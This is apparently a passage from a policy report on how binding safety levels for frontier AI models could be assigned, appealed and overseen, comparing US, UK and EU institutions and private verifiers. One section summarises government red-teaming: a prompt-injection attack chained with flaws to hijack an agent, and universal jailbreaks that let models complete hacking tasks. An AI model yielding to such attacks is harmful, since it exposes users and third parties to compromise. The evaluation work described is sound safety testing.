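2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary may pick a hearing officer to conduct the hearing, but must personally make the final decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
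4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding of imminent risk.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above it.

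A slow hearing would hurt the government more than the developer. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decided on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. If the decision came after day 45, the provisional order would already have lapsed. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, or a second provisional order on the same facts.

The developer's position is weaker in court. No judge could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A lawsuit against the final order would not automatically suspend it. The court would have to set a timetable within 10 days, but the bill gives no deadline for a judgment, so the order could expire before the court ruled. Meanwhile, disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to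 prison for up to 10 years.

A developer could ask the judge for a stay, which suspends an order during a lawsuit. Courts consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect the government and the public. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's request to stay the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, even though the judges thought the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

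The developer could also apply to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. This is a form of reassessment, because the Secretary must lift the order once the risk is no longer imminent.

Section 8 does not assign safety levels, and Congress would have to change several parts of it to cover them. New filters can end an emergency by reducing the risk from a model's use, but they would not justify lowering the model's safety level, which depends on the model without its safeguards.

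The burden of proof would change too. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a model gets the higher level when there is doubt, the agency should have to prove only that it tested competently and could not rule out the dangerous ability. The developer would then have to show that the model lacks that ability.

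The bar on early lawsuits is tolerable for an order that lasts 45 days, but a provisional level could last much longer, so it would need its own time limit. The duty to share all information is also too broad for safety levels, because a developer could train its next model on the assessor's secret test questions. The agency could instead show the questions to outside experts who represent the developer and promise not to pass them on.

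### Drug, nuclear, European and export appeals

| Route | Who may use it | Who decides | Effect meanwhile | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act hearing | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce | The order stands | 30 days |
| FDA dispute resolution | The company that applied | A more senior FDA official | The drug stays off the market | 30 days for each appeal |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hearing | The applicant and people whose interests the licence may affect | A three-member board, then the commissioners | New reactors usually wait; some changes to existing licences take effect at once | Often months or years |
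| EU courts | The company concerned; outsiders only in narrow circumstances | Judges | The decision stands unless a judge suspends it | Eight months and over two years in two recent cases |
| US export controls | Anybody "directly and adversely affected" | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The decision stands unless the Under Secretary grants a stay | A "reasonable time" |

The FDA's internal appeal is the simplest to copy. A company must first ask the office that made the decision to reconsider it, without submitting new data, according to FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017). It can then appeal to the next manager up. Companies cannot appeal advice, because they don't have to follow it. FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution* gives a 30-day limit for the response. An AI agency could use the same process to correct obvious mistakes, though the senior official might be reluctant to overrule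 a colleague.

The FDA's formal hearings are far slower. Vanda, a drug company, applied in 2018 to sell a sleeping drug as a treatment for jet lag, and submitted five clinical trials. The FDA holds a hearing only if there is a "genuine and substantial issue of fact" (D.C. Circuit, 2025), and it decided that there was none. The court disagreed, and ruled that the FDA may not refuse a hearing where such an issue exists, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025).

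By 2024 the application had been pending for almost 2,000 days. The FDA has since granted a hearing, which Vanda believes may be the first on a drug in more than 40 years, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing*. An AI developer could not wait that long. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5 after 84 days.

Companies also have trouble getting courts to review an agency's decisions. When the FDA will not approve a drug application in its current form, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. In a lawsuit against the agency, Vanda (2026) complains that this lets the FDA avoid issuing a final denial, and cites a 2022 ruling that courts cannot review such letters. An AI agency could likewise keep a safety level "provisional" indefinitely unless the law made it final after a fixed time.

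The NRC's hearings are more open. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licence may affect can demand a hearing, not just the company applying. They must raise a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. The board usually has one lawyer and two technical members, and the applicant has the burden of proof. These hearings can be slow, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to streamline them.

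In the EU, a developer generally has about two months to ask the General Court to annul a European Commission decision. Two cases on the Commission's classification of online companies show how long a ruling might take. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its status as a "gatekeeper" in November 2023. The court refused to suspend the decision in the meantime, and ruled for the Commission after eight months under a fast procedure. It took more than two years to reject a similar challenge by the retailer Zalando to its status as a very large online platform.

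EU judges allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. When reviewing a fine, they can also replace the Commission's figure with their own.

US export control law gives a company the least protection. *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules gives a company 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who need not hold a hearing and whose decision is final. This process excludes decisions on whether to remove a company from the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports.

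The export control statute exempts almost all decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that normally lets courts review agency actions. The exemption is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency exceeded its legal powers (*ultra vires*).

The argument that an agency exceeded its legal authority seldom works, and the D.C. Circuit has called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji Esquel, a spinning company in Xinjiang, to the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas explained for the court that the agency must have plainly broken a clear and specific prohibition, not just made an ordinary legal or factual mistake. Judges also give the agency additional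 deference on national security.

*Contrary to National Security*, a law journal article, contrasts the Entity List with a Defense Department list that the APA did cover. In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block its listing by the department, partly because the department had explained its decision badly. The difference matters for AI because the order against Fable 5 was based on export control law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could sue to stop any federal restriction that officials imposed on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8.

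### How far judges defer to an agency

Under the APA, a judge asks whether the agency's choice of level was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether she would have chosen the same one. The leading case on technical predictions is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radiation into the environment, though nobody had yet built a permanent store. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

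This deference depended on the NRC having openly considered the uncertainty and on the assumption serving a limited purpose. In the same month, the court ruled against the government in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, because a road safety agency had dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. An agency that placed an AI model at a high level would therefore be fairly safe on appeal if it published its doubts and explained why they led to that level. It would probably lose if it gave a rival model with the same abilities a lower level without explaining the difference.

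Vanda's record fits this pattern. It won the right to a hearing on its sleeping drug, but lost when it asked judges to overrule the FDA's refusal to speed up its review of a stomach drug. The judges found that the agency had considered all the available evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug* (2025).

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. For the previous 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, they had accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The ruling did not change the Administrative Procedure Act's deferential review of facts and policy. It also recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term.

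Suppose a statute reserves the highest level for models that give novices "serious help" with biological weapons. A judge would decide what "serious help" means, but would defer to the agency's well-explained finding that a particular model gives it. If Congress wants the agency to settle the definition as well, it should tell the agency to define the levels by regulation.

Donohue (2026) argues that courts have become less willing to defer on national security and expects the APA to play a larger part. That would help a developer only where the APA applies. *Loper Bright* probably widened the gap between ordinary review and the *ultra vires* review available for export controls, since it strengthened ordinary review but did not relax the *ultra vires* test.

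### Judges or a technical panel

Many disputes over levels would be about elicitation. For example, an assessor might fine-tune a model on 2,000 laboratory protocols and find that its score on a biology test rises from 30% to 75%. The assessor might conclude that the training brought out an ability the model already had, while the developer might argue that the protocols taught the model something new.

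The appeal involves two disagreements. The first is about the rule: whether a level should count abilities that a misuser could add by cheap fine-tuning. The agency should answer this in advance, and a judge can review its answer. The second is about whether the protocols added the ability. This is a question of fact, which a technical panel could test by giving the same training to a weaker model that everybody agrees lacks the ability. If that model also reached 75%, the protocols probably supplied most of the knowledge. If it reached only 40%, the assessor's explanation would be more plausible, though not certain, because stronger models may learn faster.

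A judge cannot easily run such an experiment and would have to choose between two sets of expert statements. Judges faced this kind of problem in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect how its models work after delivery. Another judge had already found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model inside the government's secure systems.

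A panel would be hard to fill with independent experts, because most people who can judge elicitation work for a developer, used to, or hope to. It might also repeat the whole assessment and make the appeal slow, so it should have a short deadline and rule only on the disputed tests.

FDA's *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Internal Review of Decisions* (1998) lets companies ask for a scientific advisory committee to review a dispute, but the agency can decline. The NRC's mixed board is a better model for binding levels, because its technical members decide the case instead of advising. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court required that a Senate-confirmed official be able to review the rulings of patent judges. A similar rule would probably prevent a U.S. panel's decisions from being final within the government, so the head of the agency should be able to reverse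 them, but only with published reasons. Courts would then review the law, the procedure and those reasons.

### Levels that are too low

A developer has reason to appeal only when a level is too high. Suppose an assessor grades 100 models and places ten too high and ten too low. If developers appeal against all ten high levels and win eight times, two models remain too high and ten too low. The appeals have removed errors, but most of the remaining ones are dangerous. The assessor's staff may also learn that developers challenge only strict decisions.

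The FRONTIER Act has this imbalance. The bill gives nobody a way to appeal if the Secretary does nothing about a danger that a verifier has referred. Courts would probably not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. A published decision to assign a low level would be easier to challenge, because it is an action with reasons that a judge can examine.

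The challenger must also have the right to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit by doctors who thought the FDA had made an abortion drug too easy to obtain. The Court found that the change had not injured them. Someone who feared a future AI-assisted attack would face the same objection. The Constitution's injury requirement does not apply to an agency's own hearings, so an agency can hear people whom a court would turn away.

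States have a better claim than most to bring a challenge. Their residents would suffer in an attack, their lawyers can handle confidential files, and state attorneys general who opt in would already receive verifiers' reports under the FRONTIER Act. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge a federal refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. But each of the 50 states could bring its own challenge, and some might do so to win votes or protect a local company.

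Two cases show that a state also needs an explicit right of appeal in the statute. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, states objected when the federal government loosened export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. The appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to remove controls as well as decisions to impose them. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas challenged a licence for a nuclear waste store. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because Texas had sent the NRC comments but had not become a party to the licensing proceeding.

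Rival assessors have the expertise that states often lack, and they may have drawn out an ability that the official assessor missed. But a private assessor could also attack a competitor's decisions to win over that competitor's clients, or a developer could pay an assessor to delay another developer's launch. An agency could reduce the problem of commercially motivated challenges by requiring the challenger to disclose its funding and submit a repeatable test.

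Public appeals could be useful because independent researchers often find new jailbreaks and better prompts after a model's release, but outsiders see little of the evidence. The FDA generally refuses internal appeals by outsiders for this reason and adds that they cannot judge how a decision affects a product's development. That reasoning is sound for someone who merely dislikes a decision but weak for a researcher who can demonstrate an ability the assessment missed, because the body assigning levels needs only to repeat the demonstration.

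Customers may also want to challenge levels, usually because they consider them too strict. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions that another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order against Fable 5 eleven days after Anthropic received it. Giving "any affected person" a right to appeal would therefore allow challenges from those who think a level is too strict as well as those who think it is too lenient, and companies that want access to a model would probably have more money for lawyers than people who fear it.

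A more selective rule would let states and qualified assessors appeal against a low level, and let anyone with new, repeatable evidence petition to reopen it. The agency would have to answer a petition within 30 days and give reasons. The law could also fund a public advocate with access to the full file and the power to appeal. Many US states pay a similar advocate to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. The advocate could look for levels that are too low without waiting for an outsider to find the evidence.

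These challenges should not normally stop a launch, because rivals would then file them to block launches. The panel could impose stricter safeguards during the appeal if the new evidence was strong. But a developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait until a short challenge period has ended and the panel has decided any challenges it accepted.

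## Whether government institutes could do it

A government agency is the obvious candidate to assign safety levels and defend them on appeal. The case for one has three premises: only the state can compel a developer to cooperate, only the state can use classified knowledge of weapons, and a government assessor takes no money from the companies it judges.

Only a state can fine a developer for refusing access or forbid a release, so an assessor needs a government's legal backing. But the government does not have to employ the testers. Company law often requires large firms to open their books to private auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require very large AI developers to open their records to private IVOs.

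A state's power over developers also stops at its border. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but could run only some tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI (2026) had to base its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

By default, only governments have access to classified knowledge, but they can share it. Sexton expects only that private auditors would find classified information "more cumbersome" to use than an agency would. Auditors could hold security clearances, as employees of defence contractors do, or the government could run the few classified tests itself and pass on only the results. A drawback of classified tests is that independent biologists cannot spot bad questions in tests they are not allowed to read.

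A tax-funded assessor does not lose a client when it is strict. But governments have their own reasons to want AI companies to succeed. They buy models and compete for investment, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. Developers can also influence an agency's budget without paying into it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI plainly needs the money, but an assessor that relies on developers to lobby for its budget is not fully independent of them.

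### Independence from industry and from politicians

An assessor is independent of industry if developers cannot reward or punish it for the levels it assigns, whether through fees, jobs or access to models. It is independent of political leaders if they cannot choose a particular model's level, suppress a result or remove staff over an unwelcome finding, though they may write the law and the scale. Courts and legislators can still hold such an assessor to account.

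Under political pressure, a government might lower a model's safety level to help a national champion or raise it to punish a company it dislikes. Sexton sees this danger in the order against Fable 5, which did not result from a systematic evaluation. Another company had found the jailbreak and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton asks whether the administration would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, or whether it was predisposed to punish Anthropic after their falling-out over defence work.

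The administration never explained what made Fable 5 different, so nobody outside the government can answer that question. In August, several Democratic senators asked the administration to set out its policy on limiting access to advanced models (*Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

### CAISI in 2026

In April, the government removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, four days after he became CAISI's director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic for the removal. A director who comes from a developer may have a conflict of interest, but the government could have dealt with that before hiring Burns, or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

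His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that he resigned. Khanna calls it a resignation in one passage but in another cites reports that the White House ousted him, so the reason he left is unclear. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them.

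CAISI still publishes some of its research, although ABC News reported that it had stopped. NIST's publication list includes assessments of three Chinese models released since June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. But none of the assessments listed since June is of an American model, and the public has seen few of the results of CAISI's earlier work. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, by the time every major US developer had agreed to pre-release tests, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

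In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but informal reporting leaves no record that outsiders could check.

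Others reply that closeness to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Presidential backing certainly influences developers. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no law required it to. The argument about money is weaker, because the president had requested a larger budget for CAISI months before the new arrangement.

This kind of influence suits an adviser better than a body that assigns binding levels. A developer that knows the assessor answers to the White House has good reason to complain there instead of to an appeal panel, and its rivals would then have to do the same.

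### What government tests have found

The tests that governments have published, or that developers have described, led to several repairs. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought the product's other protections would keep attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

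OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The product was already on sale, so the test improved its security without affecting its release. Short deadlines are risky because CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, and an assessor that had to report then would have said so.

UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to helpful-only models and to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its filters, enforcement and product configuration, then let UK AISI try again. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one.

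Safeguards meant to stop models from helping with hacking held up less well in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. UK AISI then found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long hacking tasks, apparently without weakening its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company worked to block the specific jailbreaks and released the model, although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

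OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 were more encouraging. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after repairs. The two sets of results are compatible, because an automated search can miss what human experts find, and UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which a criminal could not. They still support different verdicts on whether the safeguards were adequate for a model graded High, and only OpenAI's verdict counted.

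The institutes have mostly measured how far Chinese models trail the leaders. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes published these results a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but neither institute had any power over that release.

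CAISI ran the American models in that comparison with their system-level safeguards off, as an assessor assigning a level would have to. It was less strict about sources in its report on GLM-5.2, which used the developer's test results as well as CAISI's own. That is reasonable in a survey of a model's abilities, but an assessor should not assign a low level because of a developer's unverified score.

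None of these tests is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a launch. OpenAI says it staged the release of GPT-5.6 because of a government request, which followed a preview of the company's plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI does not mention a test result.

### Four government bodies compared

The ratings below are for the task of assigning binding safety levels to frontier models for every major danger, which is harder than what any of the four bodies does now.

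| Requirement | CAISI | NSA | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear scale | Weak: it measures abilities but has no levels to assign | Partial: two grades, for hacking only, with a secret threshold | Weak: it measures abilities but has no levels to assign | Partial: two public grades, based mostly on training compute |
| Legal authority | Weak: its agreements with developers are voluntary | Weak: a designation imposes no safeguards | Weak: no statute gives it powers | Partial: it can demand tests and the Commission can fine, but neither can add grades |
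| Access before release | Partial: the major US developers have agreed, but can withdraw | Partial: only developers that join the scheme give access | Partial: often deep, but Anthropic left it out for Mythos 5.1 | Weak: the AI Act largely exempts models still in development |
| Staff and computing power | Weak: 20 to 30 staff in March, and departures since | Partial: great expertise in hacking, but no role in testing for biological risks | Strong: over 100 technical staff, who have tested more than 30 models | Partial: about 40 safety staff before its expansion, with senior posts hard to fill |
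| Time | Weak: about a week for each of two Claude models | Partial: up to 30 days, with an unclear start | Weak: 3 to 8 days for recent Claude models, and unfinished tests of Astra | Weak: it can set deadlines for answers, but has no secure testing period before launch |
| Confidentiality | Partial: the law protects trade secrets, but not all of its own hazardous findings | Strong: it has classified systems and cleared staff | Partial: developers share sensitive details, but under voluntary agreements | Strong: Article 78 protects secrets and limits what officials may request |
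| Appeal | Weak: it has no binding decisions and no procedure | Weak: the executive order provides none | Weak: it has no binding decisions and no procedure | Partial: developers can go to court or seek reassessment, but both can be slow |
| Independence from industry | Partial: taxes fund it, but developers can refuse access | Partial: taxes fund it, but developers can leave the scheme | Partial: taxes fund it, but developers can refuse access | Strong: public money funds it, and refusing access can bring a fine |
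| Independence from politicians | Weak: its directors have no secure term, and officials have held back reports | Weak: it belongs to the Defense Department, and its designations are secret | Partial: it belongs to a ministry, but publishes findings on American models | Partial: it belongs to the Commission, which must give reasons that courts can review |

More money would fix few of the weak entries, since even UK AISI depends on developers' consent. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says the institute has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the computing needed for tests costs more than before, and that some testers say they get far less time.

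Joint testing could also make it harder for one government to suppress results. The Kimi K3 assessment was joint, so if the US government had blocked publication, the UK institute would have had the same results and could have published them. Developers might be less willing to accept joint testing of their own unreleased models, and a government that wanted to suppress a result could stop taking part. But a standing agreement to test together would make suppression more noticeable.

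### Protecting an agency from political pressure

Congress could give the decisions to a commission, as it did for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, so a new president normally cannot appoint a majority until the third year. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A head of CAISI with the same protection could not lawfully have been removed after four days without one of those reasons.

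This protection has become unreliable. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 without citing any of those grounds, and in September the Supreme Court let him keep a member of the Federal Trade Commission out of office while it considered her case. A US assessor therefore needs safeguards that still work after the president replaces its leaders. A statute could require the assessor to publish each level and the reasons for it by a fixed date, along with any instruction from a political official about a particular model. A new director could still change a level, but would have to do so publicly and give reasons.

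A commission would also be slower than a single director, because its members have to agree. Its staff could assign most levels, leaving the commissioners to hear disputes and approve changes to the scale. The US dispute over the president's power to remove officials does not arise in Britain, so Parliament could give the head of UK AISI a fixed term and leave the rest of the institute as it is.

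The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which would protect the technical work in a different way. These centres are privately run but work mainly for the government under long contracts. The candidates include the MITRE National Security Engineering Center and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

Such a centre would have withstood some of what happened to CAISI. The White House could not easily have dismissed its director, who is not a political appointee, and the centre can pay its staff above the federal scale because they are not civil servants. But the agency that sponsors a centre decides what work it gets and usually whether it may publish. The White House could still have kept the centre's reports from the public, as it did CAISI's, unless the contract guaranteed a right to publish.

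The proposal is also limited to hacking, because the executive order covers nothing else. For other dangers, the government could turn to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Most of them, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are research centres of the same legal type, with deep knowledge of nuclear weapons and some knowledge of biology. However, Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on testing models in the laboratory, so a contract to assess models would have to rule out partnerships with the models' developers.

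Having a separate standard-setter define the safety levels would make favouritism easier to see. Suppose the White House wants a friendly developer's model rated level 2, although the model's test results meet the published definition of level 3. An agency that controls both the definition and the rating can redefine level 3 and call the change a technical update. If another body controls the definition, the agency has to either misapply it in public or publicly ask for a change.

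The Federation of American Scientists suggests a limited version of this. NIST, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, would publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. Safety levels could work the same way, with one body writing the criteria and another applying them, but this would offer little protection if both answered to the same cabinet secretary. NIST and the AI office proposed in the FRONTIER Act would both be part of the Commerce Department.

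### The office in the FRONTIER Act

The bill relies on the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security for almost everything, but it creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. Senators would therefore have no confirmation hearing to question the candidate about conflicts of interest. The bill also sets no fixed term for the post.

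The new official would have 180 days from the bill's passage to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and procedures for confidential incident reports. That period would include the time it takes to find an Under Secretary and recruit staff. The office would also have to license the IVOs, review what developers submit and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The bill authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special power to hire or pay experts, and lets it charge only limited fees.

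The bill's forerunner, the Great American AI Act, would have given much of this work to CAISI, with special authority to pay technical experts more. It would also have authorised $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Lawmakers tried to add similar funding to another bill in June, but a procedural rule kept them from formally introducing their amendments.

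The sponsors could still add a budget and hiring powers to the FRONTIER Act, and Congress often funds an office through a separate spending bill. But if the Act passed unchanged, the Under Secretary would start with fewer resources than CAISI has today. The Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary, would also decide whether to issue an emergency order against a model.

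## Whether licensed private assessors could do it

Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms would do most of the examining that the bill's small government office could not do itself. A private assessor can pay specialists market salaries, and a new president cannot dismiss its director. But it needs clients, and very few developers are large enough to be required to hire one.

### From voluntary certificates to compulsory verification

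*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) set out an early version of the idea. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and Fathom, two US policy organisations, proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

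Ball argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing certifiers could try different standards. Ball also wanted the certifiers to examine companies instead of single models, because developers change their models almost weekly. But a certificate for a whole company could not replace a safety level for each model.

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar scheme in 2025 as SB 813. An early version would have had the state attorney general designate the private bodies and let developers use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would have weakened the threat of lawsuits before anyone knew how reliable the certificates were. The bill did not become law that year.

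| | Ball's proposal | SB 813, early form | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have a choice? | Yes | Yes | No, if it is very large |
| Who authorises the assessors? | Government | State attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Whom does the scheme protect from lawsuits? | The developer | The developer | The assessor |

### What an IVO would do

To get a licence under the House of Representatives bill, a firm would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check corrections, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry.

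Each IVO proposes its own tests, so two IVOs could measure the same ability differently. Any scale of safety levels would need common tests. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could include common tests in them, but the bill does not require this.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
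- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- The IVO is no longer independent of the AI industry.
- Models that it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its duties under the bill's verification rules.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model it verified proves inadequately protected if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs good reason not to overlook dangers, but it also rewards them for listing every conceivable weakness. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to tell which few matter.

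Besides its six-monthly reports, an IVO would have to send the government and the developer a supplementary report within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. It would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. That deadline starts only when the IVO concludes that such a risk exists, so a hesitant IVO could take much longer to report it.

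An IVO would be almost completely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would need "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the bill and the government's rules could not lose the case. A practical reason for this protection is that the bill counts more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident as a catastrophe, and few small firms could insure themselves against a claim of that size. But the protection also covers careless work, so the threat of losing its licence would have to keep an IVO careful.

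The scheme would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO from the day the first one with spare capacity got its licence, so the duty would never begin if no firm qualified. Even if such an IVO were licensed as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait until August 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until February 2029.

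### The auditors in the White House accord

The largest US developers have meanwhile promised to hire auditors without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

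1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

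The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

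| | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | To have an outsider assess whether their controls work | Whether the auditor will run its own tests of the models |
| Independence | To use an "independent" auditor | What counts as independent, and whether the auditor may do other work for the company |
| Reporting | To have the auditor report to a committee of the board | Whether the government or the public will see the findings |
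| Timing | To hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |

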